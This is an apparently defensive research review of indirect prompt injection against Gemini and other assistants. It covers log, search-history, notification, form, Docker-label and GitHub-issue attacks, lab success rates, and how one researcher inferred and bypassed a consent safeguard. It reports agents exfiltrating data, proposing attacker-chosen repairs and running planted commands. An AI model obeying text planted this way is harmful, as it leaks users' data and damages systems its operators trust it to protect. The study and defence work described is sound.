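Tenable claims that its two routes into Gemini require "almost no social engineering". That is fair for planting a log entry, which doesn't involve the victim. It is less convincing for the search history, since the attacker has to lure the victim to a web page and later needs them to click an unexplained link that appears in reply to "hello". The victim must also have switched personalisation on. Even so, the victim has to do less than in the familiar hostile web page attack, where the user has to ask the assistant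 to read the page. Here, opening the page once was enough to plant the searches, which remained in the history after the victim had left.

Google took longer to fix this flaw. It paid a bounty within a week but was still working on the fix on 10 July, when Tenable had planned to publish, and asked for a delay until 25 July. It then told Tenable that it had rolled back the vulnerable model. Google also said it was continuing to harden search personalisation and that its general defences against prompt injection gave further protection. Tenable rated this flaw medium as well.

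### The Browsing Tool as a way out

The third flaw let an attacker who had already put text into Gemini's input get data out, but it gave outsiders no new way to put text there.

By then Google had made it harder to leak data through Gemini's answers. Tenable found that Gemini sent links through a google.com address, cut off suspicious output and no longer displayed images from outside servers. Images are particularly useful to an attacker because a browser fetches them without a click. If an image's address contains private data, the browser sends that data out as soon as the answer appears.

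These measures all apply to what Gemini displays, but the Browsing Tool runs earlier, while Gemini is still preparing its answer. Gemini uses the tool to fetch web pages, for example to summarise them, which requires sending each page's address to the server that hosts it. Tenable's advisory on this flaw, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, describes how a prompt could make Gemini put the user's saved information in that address. Logging the request on the attacker's server was then enough to capture the information, whatever the page contained.

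Gemini refused the researchers' first attempt, a plain instruction to send the saved information to an outside website. It complied when they imitated the wording of its internal browsing commands, which they had seen in the "Show thinking" display. Their server recorded a request containing the mock victim's data. Gemini sent it without requiring the user to confirm or click anything, which probably explains why Tenable rated this flaw high and the other two medium.

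Nassi and colleagues also got data out by having a web address opened, but in the browser on the victim's phone, whereas Tenable used a tool inside Gemini. Tenable writes that combining the Browsing Tool with a successful injection gave it a reliable path from start to finish, but its written account doesn't describe such a run. Tenable tested the Browsing Tool with a prompt made for the purpose, and its search-history attack ends with a link that the victim has to click. The combination is plausible, since both flaws were open from April to mid-June 2025 and both attacks targeted the saved information.

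Google said on 18 June that it had fixed the flaw, and Tenable confirmed the next day that the attack no longer worked. The advisory says that Google now stops indirect prompt injections from sending data out through browsing, but doesn't explain how.

| | Cloud Assist | Search personalisation | Browsing Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in an attack | Way in, through server logs | Way in, through past searches | Way out, through a web request |
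| What the attacker had to do first | Send a web request to a public-facing service | Get the victim to open a web page | Get instructions into Gemini by some other route |
| What Tenable showed with a mock victim | Phishing link in a log summary | Link containing saved information | Saved information arriving at an outside server |
| Click needed to complete the theft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google's fix | No clickable links in log summaries | Vulnerable model rolled back | Block on sending data out through browsing |
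| Reported to Google | 19 December 2024 | 4 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Fix confirmed by Google | 5 March 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 18 June 2025 |

### How often planted log entries work

Tenable's log test worked on a finished product, but it did not show how often the attack would succeed, or what would happen if the assistant could repair systems as well as explain them. Several groups have since studied both questions in the laboratory, using their own set-ups instead of Cloud Assist.

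The experiment in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) is the closest match to Cloud Assist's task. Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as a security analyst and read artificial log entries, some of which recorded attacks such as an attempted break-in to a database. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each malicious entry contained a planted instruction meant to make the model overlook the attack. The instruction was in a field that a real attacker could fill in, such as the User-Agent header or an attempted username. Pandey and Bhujang tested all 48 combinations of four kinds of instruction, four levels of defence and the three tasks, with 120 malicious entries in each.

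Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never got the model to classify an attack as harmless. Falsely claiming to be the security administrator worked much better, as did imitating the end of the log and then adding a reassuring verdict. Tenable's use of brackets was similar to this last method.

| Defence | False authority, when classifying | Imitated end of log, when summarising |
|---|---|---|
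| None | 68% | 96% |
| Tags around each field and a warning that the contents are untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| The same, plus a filter for suspicious words | 22% | 27% |
| Tags and warning, with the answer restricted to fixed forms | 33% | 38% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable. In 96% of cases with no defence, the imitated ending led the model to leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act. The model never explicitly labelled an attack as harmless in this condition, so a monitor that looked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases. The figures come from one small model and invented logs, so they are weak evidence of the rate for Gemini. The difference between tasks is more likely to apply to Gemini, because a summary can mislead in so many ways.

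*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had tools, unlike Pandey and Bhujang's model. A first version of the paper came out in August 2025, a month before Tenable's post. The agents were built for AIOps, or AI for IT operations, and they investigate faults in a company's systems and propose or carry out repairs. To do this they read telemetry, which means logs, performance measurements and traces (records of how a request moved through the system).

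The attacker in this study has no inside knowledge of the target and can only use its public website. An automated tool first explores the site to find every place that accepts input. It then sends malformed requests, with the planted text in the headers, cookies and form fields, and asks for pages that don't exist. The researchers aimed for errors because applications reliably log them, usually with the input that caused them, which engineers need to find the fault. On a test application that imitates a social network, 120 requests produced 29 poisoned records.

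In the main experiment, the errors also triggered the agent, because more than 100 within a minute set off an alert that started the investigation. The attacker could therefore get the agent to read the planted text without waiting for an engineer to ask a question. On the scale Nassi and colleagues use for triggers, this would score the full 3 points.

Pasquini and colleagues wrote their planted text as a false explanation of the errors with a matching repair, rather than as an order. In one example, the text blamed the errors on an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controlled. The agent had been told to find a cause and a remedy, and the log entry supplied both. The agent accepted them and added the server's exact version number, which it had looked up itself. This correct detail would have reassured an engineer asked to approve the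 upgrade.

The researchers tested two designs of agent, each with two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), on three applications. The attacker had one of three goals, namely to add a malicious software source, to downgrade a program to a version with known flaws, or to weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 runs in total. In 90% of the runs, on average, the agent ended up proposing what the attacker wanted. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the more capable GPT-4.1. By application, it ranged from 97% on the social network to 82% on a hotel booking system, where the only record an attacker could influence was the web address of each request, and the encoding of addresses garbled the text. (The paper also counts 13 failures in the 60 hotel runs, which would make 78%.)

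The 90% figure counts runs in which the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, according to another language model that acted as judge. It does not measure how many systems the attacker could have taken over. The researchers checked 20 of the judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The applications also had no real faults, so there was no true explanation for the agent to choose over the attacker's false one. Both OpenAI models are now old.

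The comparison with ordinary prompt injections may be the most useful result. For the combination that had been easiest to attack, Pasquini and colleagues replaced their false diagnosis with ten standard injection phrases collected from the internet. None worked, and in just over half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. Someone who tested the agent only with well-known phrases would have concluded that it was safe.

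*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared more recent models. Shah wrote 32 attacks in the style of logs, error reports and other records from Amazon's cloud, and 10 harmless records as controls. Eight models had to investigate these records using tools for reading data and running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged. Each model received each attack five times under three sets of standing instructions. For two of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which the first dangerous command was exactly the planted one.

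| Model | Told it may investigate and fix | Told to report and not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Adding two sentences to the standing instructions greatly reduced how often every vulnerable model issued the planted command, although Llama still did so in almost a third of cases. Claude Sonnet never issued a planted command as written, but in 19.4% of runs it issued some other command that Shah counts as dangerous. It issued no such commands on the harmless records, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised an attack, removed the suspicious web address from the planted command and then issued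 the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software had let it through.

Shah's agents could issue any command. He acknowledges that commercial products may be more restricted, which would make his figures an upper limit. He classified commands as dangerous or safe using simple text patterns that he did not validate. His Gemini figure is for a Google model running in his own test software, so it doesn't show how Cloud Assist would have behaved.

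Tenet, an Israeli security start-up, demonstrated the attack on commercial tools at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026. According to SC Media, the attacker sends a request that Cloudflare, a website security company, blocks as hostile. Cloudflare logs the blocked request, including its User-Agent header, the same field that Tenable had used. When a user later asks an AI coding agent to review and fix the errors, the agent reads the header and makes harmful changes. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the log holds the blocked request word for word. The attacker's text therefore reaches the agent even though the firewall blocked the request.

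Tenet also planted false reports in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and has to accept them from any visitor's browser. According to TechSpective (2026), the agents of more than 100 organisations acted on a planted error in a controlled test. That would be the best evidence so far that the problem exists outside laboratories, but the number comes from Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks.

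Agents don't always follow injected instructions. Eye Security found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that reads its own logs to solve problems, stored header values from outsiders in those logs unchanged. When the researchers planted text this way in a sandbox, the agent detected it and raised an alert. OpenClaw's maintainers changed the software anyway, which seems wise given how much the results above vary with the model and the wording.

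### Taking strangers' words out of the log

Shah tested commercial filters designed to detect malicious instructions in text before a model reads it. Microsoft's filter caught one of his 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor caught none, although both flagged the same instructions when he presented them without the surrounding log. He thinks timestamps, service names and procedure numbers make a planted command look like routine operational text. Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that bypasses of its safety filters were outside the scope of its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

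Pasquini and colleagues propose a different defence, which does not depend on recognising an attack. Before the agent goes into service, the defenders run the attack tool against their own application with a harmless marker word in place of the planted text. If the marker appears in a telemetry field, an outsider can write to that field. The defence then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent reads them. The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still link many errors to one user. The researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, and none succeeded. They report that the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

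The defence protects only the fields that the marker reached, so it depends on a thorough search beforehand. Defenders have an advantage in this search because they can read their own source code, while an attacker has to guess. The text patterns that pick out the fields may also fail on badly structured logs, and the researchers recommend checking them by hand.

This works for logs because an agent rarely needs a visitor's exact words to find out why a server is failing. It is harder to do for search history, where the record contains only the user's words, and Gemini cannot suggest a restaurant from a placeholder such as "Query#12". Google would instead have to work out which searches the user really made, but in Tenable's attack the false ones came from the user's own browser.

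## Phone notifications and other surfaces where the pattern recurred

An Android phone gathers notifications from most of its apps, including texts, chat messages and work alerts. Gemini can read them aloud to people who are driving or cooking, but this lets anyone who can message the phone send text to Gemini. In August 2025, the month the calendar study came out, its co-author Or Yair of SafeBreach reported to Google that Gemini would follow instructions in such a message.

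### False messages from real people

On Android, Gemini's Utilities agent has a tool that fetches notification text. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (Yair, 2026) lists WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and SMS among the apps that could deliver planted text. It calls the attack surface "effectively infinite", which is an exaggeration because the attacker still needed a way to contact the victim, and the victim had to ask Gemini about their notifications. The Hacker News points out that Gemini reads notifications only on Android, so iPhone users were not exposed.

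The simplest attack only changed what Gemini told the user. In one example, Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message in which the victim's manager asked the victim to upload research documents to a Google Drive folder. The attacker had to know the manager's name for this version, but Yair found another that worked without it. Gemini had already loaded the other notifications by the time it followed the planted text, so the attacker could instruct it to attribute the fake message to the first real sender it found.

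SafeBreach concludes that attackers could have targeted millions of people without prior reconnaissance. Attackers would have needed to know very little about each victim, but they would still have had to learn how Gemini handles notifications. The figure of millions is a projection. SafeBreach published videos of the attacks working, but no success rate.

A false message of this kind is more convincing than a false calendar entry. A request to upload documents would sound out of place in a list of meeting titles and times, but people who ask for their notifications expect to hear what others have written, and managers do ask for documents. The listener also trusts both the assistant and the person named in the message.

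The listener may also have no easy way to check. Yair notes that people holding their phone can swipe down and read the notifications, so they are more likely to ask Gemini when they can't. He thinks a victim would very probably comply, which is plausible, but SafeBreach reports no test on people who didn't know about the attack.

Yair also bypassed a check that Google had added to confirm that the user wanted a sensitive action. This let him repeat most of the effects of the calendar attacks. He got Gemini to save a false fact to its long-term memory, which he says had never worked with the calendar technique.

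Yair reported his findings on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a model that screens text for hostile instructions, had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026. Users can stop Gemini from reading their notifications by disconnecting the Utilities app in Gemini's settings or withdrawing the permission in Android.

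### Forms, labels and titles in other products

Assistants from other companies have also followed instructions that arrived through minor fields. Businesses keep customer records in Salesforce's software, and its Agentforce platform lets them build AI agents that work with those records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a feature called Web-to-Lead, which puts a form on a business's website for outsiders, such as conference attendees, to fill in. Each completed form becomes a "lead", the record of a possible customer.

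The security company Noma found that an attacker could write instructions in the Description field of a Salesforce Web-to-Lead form. Apostol (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* that the attack began when an employee later asked the agent to process the lead, and that it could expose the business's customer data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025 and that it affected every organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

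Salesforce fixed the Agentforce vulnerability by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Like Google's removal of links from Cloud Assist, these measures make it harder to get data out, but visitors can still write anything in the form. Capsule Security soon found that attackers could use public forms to extract company data through both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

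A second case involves Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. An image's author can attach labels, short pieces of text that typically record a version number or a maintainer's name. Docker's assistant, Ask Gordon, read these labels when a user asked about an image. According to ThaiCERT's *Docker Users Urged to Update Immediately* (2026), the assistant then passed instructions in a label to the gateway that connects it to its tools.

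Noma, which also found this flaw, blamed two wrong assumptions. SecurityWeek reports that the assistant treated everything in an image's metadata as safe background information, while the gateway treated every request from the assistant as authorised by the user. An attacker could run commands in the command-line version of Ask Gordon but only steal data in the desktop version. Docker released a fix in November 2025, three months before the details came out, and Ask Gordon now requires confirmation before it uses these tools.

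The third attack did not require a victim to ask a question. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose developers manage the project on GitHub, a site where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to answer new issues automatically. A security researcher who publishes as adnanthekhan describes in *Clinejection* how the software copied each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands, so a stranger could write a title that made it install a malicious package. In tests on a copy of the project, the agent did so every time.

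### Which surfaces are unexpected?

A surface is unexpected if the person whose action makes the assistant read it does not think of it as holding messages from strangers. A surface can therefore be unexpected to its users and still be an obvious place for a security tester to look. Nobody has surveyed what users believe about these surfaces, so the answers below are judgements.

| Surface | Who triggers the reading | What that person probably thinks it holds | Unexpected? |
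|---|---|---|---|
| Search history | A Gemini user | Their own searches | Yes |
| Cloud logs | An engineer | The system's own records | Yes |
| Docker image labels | A developer | Technical details of a program | Yes |
| Calendar entries | A Gemini user | Their own appointments | Mostly |
| Names of shared files | A Gemini user | Their own and colleagues' documents | Mostly |
| Phone notifications | A Gemini user | Messages, some from strangers | No |
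| Email subjects | A Gemini user | Messages, many from strangers | No |
| Salesforce web forms | An employee | Enquiries from outsiders | No |
| GitHub issue titles | Whoever opens the issue | Reports from anybody | No |

Search history meets the definition most clearly, because users believe they wrote everything in it. Logs meet it too, although an engineer who knows about log injection may be more suspicious than a colleague who wants an error explained. A developer knows somebody else made a Docker image and may well distrust the program inside, but few people would expect its version label to contain instructions for their assistant.

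Calendars are a less clear example of an unexpected surface. People generally think of their calendar as their own, but those who have deleted spam invitations know that strangers can add events to it. If calendar phishing keeps growing, people may come to expect attacks there.

Notifications don't meet the definition, because everyone with a phone gets texts from unknown numbers. But users would not expect a stranger's message to change what Gemini reports a friend as having written. The danger in Yair's attack therefore comes from people's trust in the other senders, and warning people that strangers can text them would do little to help.

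The GitHub case doesn't fit the definition neatly, since the person who prompts the agent to read the text may be the attacker. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, acknowledges in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection may be possible without any direct input from the user. For an agent that starts by itself, it makes more sense to ask what the people who set it up believed. Cline's developers knew that strangers could open issues, because they had configured the agent to respond to anybody with a GitHub account.

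### What real attackers have used

*Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports no evidence that the notification attack was used against real victims. The accounts of the calendar, log and search-history attacks on Gemini also describe demonstrations by researchers.

Someone probably did exploit the Cline flaw. Adnanthekhan reported it privately on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply after several attempts, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and began replacing the credentials an attacker might have stolen, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, an unknown person used the credential that was still valid to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours.

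LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a post by grith.ai, presents the issue title as the attackers' entry point. Adnanthekhan, who found signs that somebody had tampered with Cline's build system between 31 January and 3 February, considers the issue title the most obvious route but not a proven one. The 4,000 in the headline is an approximate count of downloads, and some machines may have downloaded the tool more than once.

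There is more evidence of attempts on web pages. Google searched an archive of the public web that adds two to three billion pages a month. It looked for phrases common in prompt injections, had Gemini sort the results by intent, and checked them by hand. Many of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, but Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Some told the agent to delete the user's files, though Google thought the simple example it examined was unlikely to succeed. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number.

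Other security companies have found attempts to steal money. Forcepoint found a web page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Forcepoint also saw the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, Zscaler reported sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) describes emails, found by Barracuda, that were designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

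People expect to find strangers' words in web pages, emails and GitHub issues. Attackers may prefer these surfaces because they are easy to write to, but they are also the easiest for outside investigators to examine. Google chose to search the web for attacks partly because it is easy to observe. Nobody outside a company can search its private logs or its employees' calendars in the same way. A search for well-known phrases would also miss planted text worded like an ordinary request, such as the text Miggo used. The lack of known attacks through unexpected surfaces is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened.

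Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums advertise tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint expects organisations to start seeing planted instructions in calendar invitations within months. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives a starting price of about $150 a month for some services, which help buyers create malicious emails and PDF files. Other tools target calendar invitations and web pages. Several of the techniques were still experimental in July 2026, and Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

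## How the researchers found out what Gemini reads

The researchers who attacked Gemini did not work for Google, so they had to find out what it reads by using it. They published accounts that explain part of this work, but they wrote them after the attacks had succeeded and described few failed attempts. Readers therefore can't tell how many other sources the researchers tried and gave up on.

### Where each team started

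Tenable seems to have found its three flaws in a less orderly way than it suggests. It presents them as the result of one idea. Google had made it hard to leak data through Gemini's answers, so the researchers wondered whether they could get instructions into Gemini and have one of its tools send the data out. But Tenable reported the log flaw in December 2024, more than three months before the search-history and browsing flaws. According to its account of the log flaw, the researchers were evaluating Cloud Assist when they happened to notice that it drew on the raw log entries as well as their metadata (descriptive details about each entry). They then asked whether an outsider could have written any of the text in those entries.

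Google had already announced that Gemini read search history. Tenable's contribution was to see this as a security problem. If Gemini's answers depend on past searches, anyone who can add a search can add input to the model. The researchers therefore looked for a way to write to someone else's history.

In their paper, Nassi and colleagues describe the whole assistant, including its orchestrator, its agents and their tools, and its memory. They warn that the available agents and tools vary between the web, Android and iPhone versions of Gemini. The description comes before the attacks in the paper, but the researchers learned some of this by attacking Gemini. In SafeBreach's 2026 post, Yair recalls that they ran into Google's restrictions when they tried to chain agents together.

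They could also build on earlier work. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Rehberger first showed in February 2024 that planted text could make Gemini use a tool in a later turn. *Google Gemini*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, records which extensions (Google's name at the time for Gemini's connections to other services) he could start during an attack. The extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube ran automatically, but the Workspace extension, which gave access to the user's emails and documents, did not.

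Yair began his notification research with a product he already knew. He wanted to see what it would take to get past the defences Google had added after the calendar study, and he looked for an entry point that was broader than the calendar and more trusted by users. He found it in the Utilities agent's ability to read notifications. The calendar study had already exploited the actions this agent could take. Yair's planted text needed only minor changes from the calendar version.

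### From a source to a working attack

Once the researchers knew that Gemini read a source, they still had to find out which of its fields reached the model. This is easy for calendar titles, because Gemini reads them out when somebody asks about the week's events. A description is harder to check, since Gemini may use it without repeating it. One test is to put a different unusual word in each field and then ask Gemini about those words. SecurityWeek reports that Miggo's later attack used the event's description, so checking only the title would have missed it.

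Gemini can read content that isn't visible on the user's screen, so testers can't rely on the screen to tell what it reads. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports an example from SafeBreach. The calendar interface showed only the five most recent events and put the rest under "Show more", but Gemini still read a sixth.

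Cloud Assist let Tenable see much more directly what the model received. The best available evidence was the "Additional prompt details" section, which hid the attack from most engineers but showed exactly which brackets an attacker would have to close. Tenable doesn't say whether its researchers read that section before or after they wrote their attack.

To find out who can write to a field, a tester has to act as someone other than the user. For the calendar, this means sending invitations from a second account, which should appear to Google to belong to a stranger. Nassi and colleagues note that earlier contact between attacker and victim makes the invitation more likely to get through. Two test accounts that have been emailing each other for weeks may therefore make the calendar look more open to strangers than it is.

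A tester's own settings can mislead in the same way, and Google raised this objection. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had also demonstrated some of the 14 attacks with email subjects or document titles. That is a fair answer on whether the problem is confined to calendars, but it leaves out how they had set up their own calendars. The paper's text describes only two tests that began with an email, so most of the demonstrations depended on the calendar setting.

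For cloud logs, Tenable needed only a way to send web requests, not a second account. Search history was the hardest case because no other account can write to it, so the researchers had to work through the victim's browser. They also had to find out by experiment which searches Google would record and Gemini would process.

The researchers next had to find the trigger, a question that makes the assistant fetch the planted text. Testers can look for it by asking ordinary questions and watching what the assistant fetches. Yair also considered where people use Gemini. When its voice assistant asks a question, it opens the microphone and waits for an answer, so an attacker who controls the question can get several replies from a driver who cannot see the screen. Nassi and colleagues used equally predictable behaviour to set off the harmful action later. In one test that Wired describes, Gemini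 asked whether it could do anything else, and the user's "no" started a Zoom call.

Finally, the researchers had to find out what Gemini could do once it had read the text. Tenable listed three Google Cloud interfaces that Cloud Assist could use, covering a customer's assets, monitoring data and recommendations. Gemini's "Show thinking" display revealed the form of the internal command for the Browsing Tool. The event titles that Nassi and colleagues planted contain what look like the names of internal tools for controlling a home and opening web addresses. Their paper doesn't explain how they learned these names.

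Outsiders can't see the safeguards that limit what Gemini can do, but Yair inferred one from its effects. He planted instructions for Gemini to open a window when the user next replied "Yes" or "Thanks", and Gemini refused every time. It did open the window when the user asked directly, and when Gemini asked whether the user wanted it open and the user said yes. Yair concluded that a check probably compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output and allowed the action only if the reply made sense as consent.

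The Hacker News (2026) describes this as Yair's interpretation of black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Three results aren't enough to establish how Google built the check. Gemini might have behaved the same way if Google had trained the model itself to distrust delayed instructions. But Yair's explanation was good enough for him to work out what to try next, and that attempt succeeded.

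The next table gives the access needed for each step, judging by the tests that the researchers describe.

| What to find out | Calendar | Cloud logs | Search history | Notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemini reads the source | A Google account | A Google Cloud project | A Google account with personalisation on | An Android phone |
| Which fields reach the model | Test events | Test log entries and the prompt display | Test searches | Test messages |
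| Who can write to them | A second account, preferably a stranger's | A computer outside the project | A web page with a script | A second phone number or messaging account |
| What triggers the reading | Questions to Gemini | The log viewer's button, or questions to Cloud Assist | Questions to Gemini | Questions to Gemini, preferably spoken |
| What Gemini can do then | An Android phone and connected appliances | A project with services that Cloud Assist can query | Saved personal information and a web server | The phone and connected appliances |

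The researchers needed neither Google's permission nor special hardware, apart from an apartment with motorised windows. They did need several kinds of access. They could not have found the notification flaw with only the web version of Gemini, because that version doesn't read notifications, and they needed a cloud project to observe Cloud Assist.

### An invented inventory

A rough count gives an idea of how much there is to check. The assistant in this example is invented. It reads six sources: emails, calendar entries, documents, web pages, notifications and past searches. Each has four text fields. Three kinds of request can make the assistant read them, and the product has two clients, one for the web and one for phones. If a tester plants text in one field at a time, the number of combinations is:

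6 sources × 4 fields × 3 triggers × 2 clients = 144

A tester who seeds only documents and web pages covers:

2 sources × 4 fields × 3 triggers × 2 clients = 48

That is a third of the total, but the share of flaws the tester would find depends on which fields outsiders can write to. The 48 combinations would include every dangerous one if outsiders could write only to web pages, and none if they could write only to emails and calendar entries.

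The total of 144 includes some combinations that can't occur. If only the phone client reads notifications, as with Gemini, 12 are impossible, which leaves 132.

In other respects the total is far too low. It counts only attacks that use a single planted text, but Nassi and colleagues needed two event titles to steal the names of meetings, and Tenable's published example used three searches. The invented assistant's 24 fields make 276 pairs of different fields, plus 24 pairs in which both texts go into the same kind of field, as the two event titles did. With three triggers and two clients, these 300 pairs make 1,800 combinations. Three planted texts make 15,600 combinations, even if their order doesn't matter.

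The count also leaves out the user's settings, the tools available at that moment and anything the assistant has stored from earlier conversations. Each combination would also need many attempts, because models respond inconsistently.

The most serious omission is a source the tester doesn't know about. If the invented assistant also reads server logs, the tester's total is still 144, with no sign that a source is missing. Tenable's observation that Cloud Assist was reading logs mattered because more tests of the known sources would not have added logs to the list.

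An inventory of what an assistant reads can also help researchers find attacks that nobody has tried. Nassi and colleagues warned, without testing it, that an attacker could create a false restaurant listing on Google Maps and put instructions in the restaurant's name, which would reach anyone who asked Gemini for somewhere to eat nearby. They also warned about assistants that process incoming data without being asked, and gave Apple's automatic notification summaries as an example.

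### What Google's engineers could look up

Software engineers have a standard method, called threat modelling, for working out how somebody could attack their own products before anyone does. They often begin by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that supply data, the programs that process it and the places that store it. Arrows show where the data goes, and dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The engineers then ask what could go wrong at each crossing.

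A data-flow diagram for Cloud Assist would have an arrow from an anonymous visitor to a public-facing service, crossing a trust boundary, then one from the service to Cloud Logging and one from Cloud Logging to Cloud Assist. These arrows would show that the visitor's text could reach the model. Tenable established the same path from outside by starting at the model and working back to the visitor.

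Data-flow diagrams need some adjustment for language models, because a model may follow instructions in its data. If a diagram has an arrow from the calendar to Gemini and another from Gemini to the window controls, engineers should assume that text in the calendar can open the window, unless something outside the model prevents it. The diagrams also don't usually show what triggers a flow or how long text can sit in a store before it takes effect, so engineers would have to add the triggers themselves.

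A diagram can also contain the mistakes of the people who draw it. Engineers diagramming Google Search would naturally have listed the user as the one who writes the search history. Unless somebody had already thought of Tenable's browser trick, they would have shown the history as a trusted source and might not have investigated it further.

Nassi and colleagues began their threat modelling with what the user could lose: personal data, apps, connected devices, and the user's "mode and mood", their term for things like location and mental state. This helps in deciding which flaws matter most, but it doesn't reveal which fields reach the model, so the researchers had to find that out separately.

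Google's engineers could have looked up much of what the outside researchers had to infer. The code that builds Gemini's context determines which sources and fields go into it, and each client's configuration determines which tools are available. Google knows the rules of its safeguards, which Yair had to guess from refusals. It also knows when it records a search, which Tenable had to find out by testing. Google could settle the argument about calendar settings by counting how many accounts accept invitations from everyone.

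Google has this information, but perhaps no single employee has all of it. The people who know who can write to a calendar may not be the ones who decide what Gemini reads from it, and only someone who knows both can see the flaw. Reading the code also wouldn't show whether Gemini would obey a particular sentence in a log entry. Google's engineers would have to plant the sentence and see what happened, as Tenable did.

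## Would a scanner have found these flaws?

The researchers studied Gemini by hand, but a tool might also have found the flaws. That depends largely on where the tool can put its test text and how much its user has to tell it first. Both are fairly clear from the documentation of four open tools.

### What four open tools plant, and where

Garak is an open-source vulnerability scanner for language models. Its tests for indirect injection build a single prompt from a template. The prompt usually opens with a task, such as summarising some paragraphs, and continues with harmless text, such as a CV, a financial report, legal passages or facts about the Eiffel Tower. That text contains an instruction to output a particular phrase, for example a false statement about the Tower. The model fails if its reply contains the phrase. Anyone writing a new test has to supply the tasks, surrounding texts,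 planted instructions and phrases.

These tests put all of this directly in the prompt and write nothing to a calendar, a log or an inbox. They imitate retrieved text to check whether a model would follow instructions in it. AVID (2026), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records one such run on Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI. The model passed 215 of 256 tests that used the Eiffel Tower facts. The run tested the model alone, not an assistant that reads a user's data.

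PyRIT, Microsoft's framework for automating attacks on AI systems, can put test text in a real data store. In Microsoft's worked example *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website*, PyRIT uploads a web page to cloud storage, and the page includes an instruction to talk like a pirate. A small agent written for the example then fetches the page to answer a question about it. The tester has to supply the storage location, the code that makes the agent read the page, and a scorer that grades the reply. A second example, Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)*, plants text in a CV that an automated recruiter reads. Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow* assumes the attacker already knows the victim has an AI system that summarises uploaded files, so it doesn't cover how an attacker would find that out.

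The log Microsoft prints with the web example also shows how a scanner can report a false positive. The agent described the page in neutral English and quoted its contents, including the planted instruction. The scorer searched for the words "space pirate", found them in the quotation and recorded a successful attack, even though the agent hadn't talked like a pirate.

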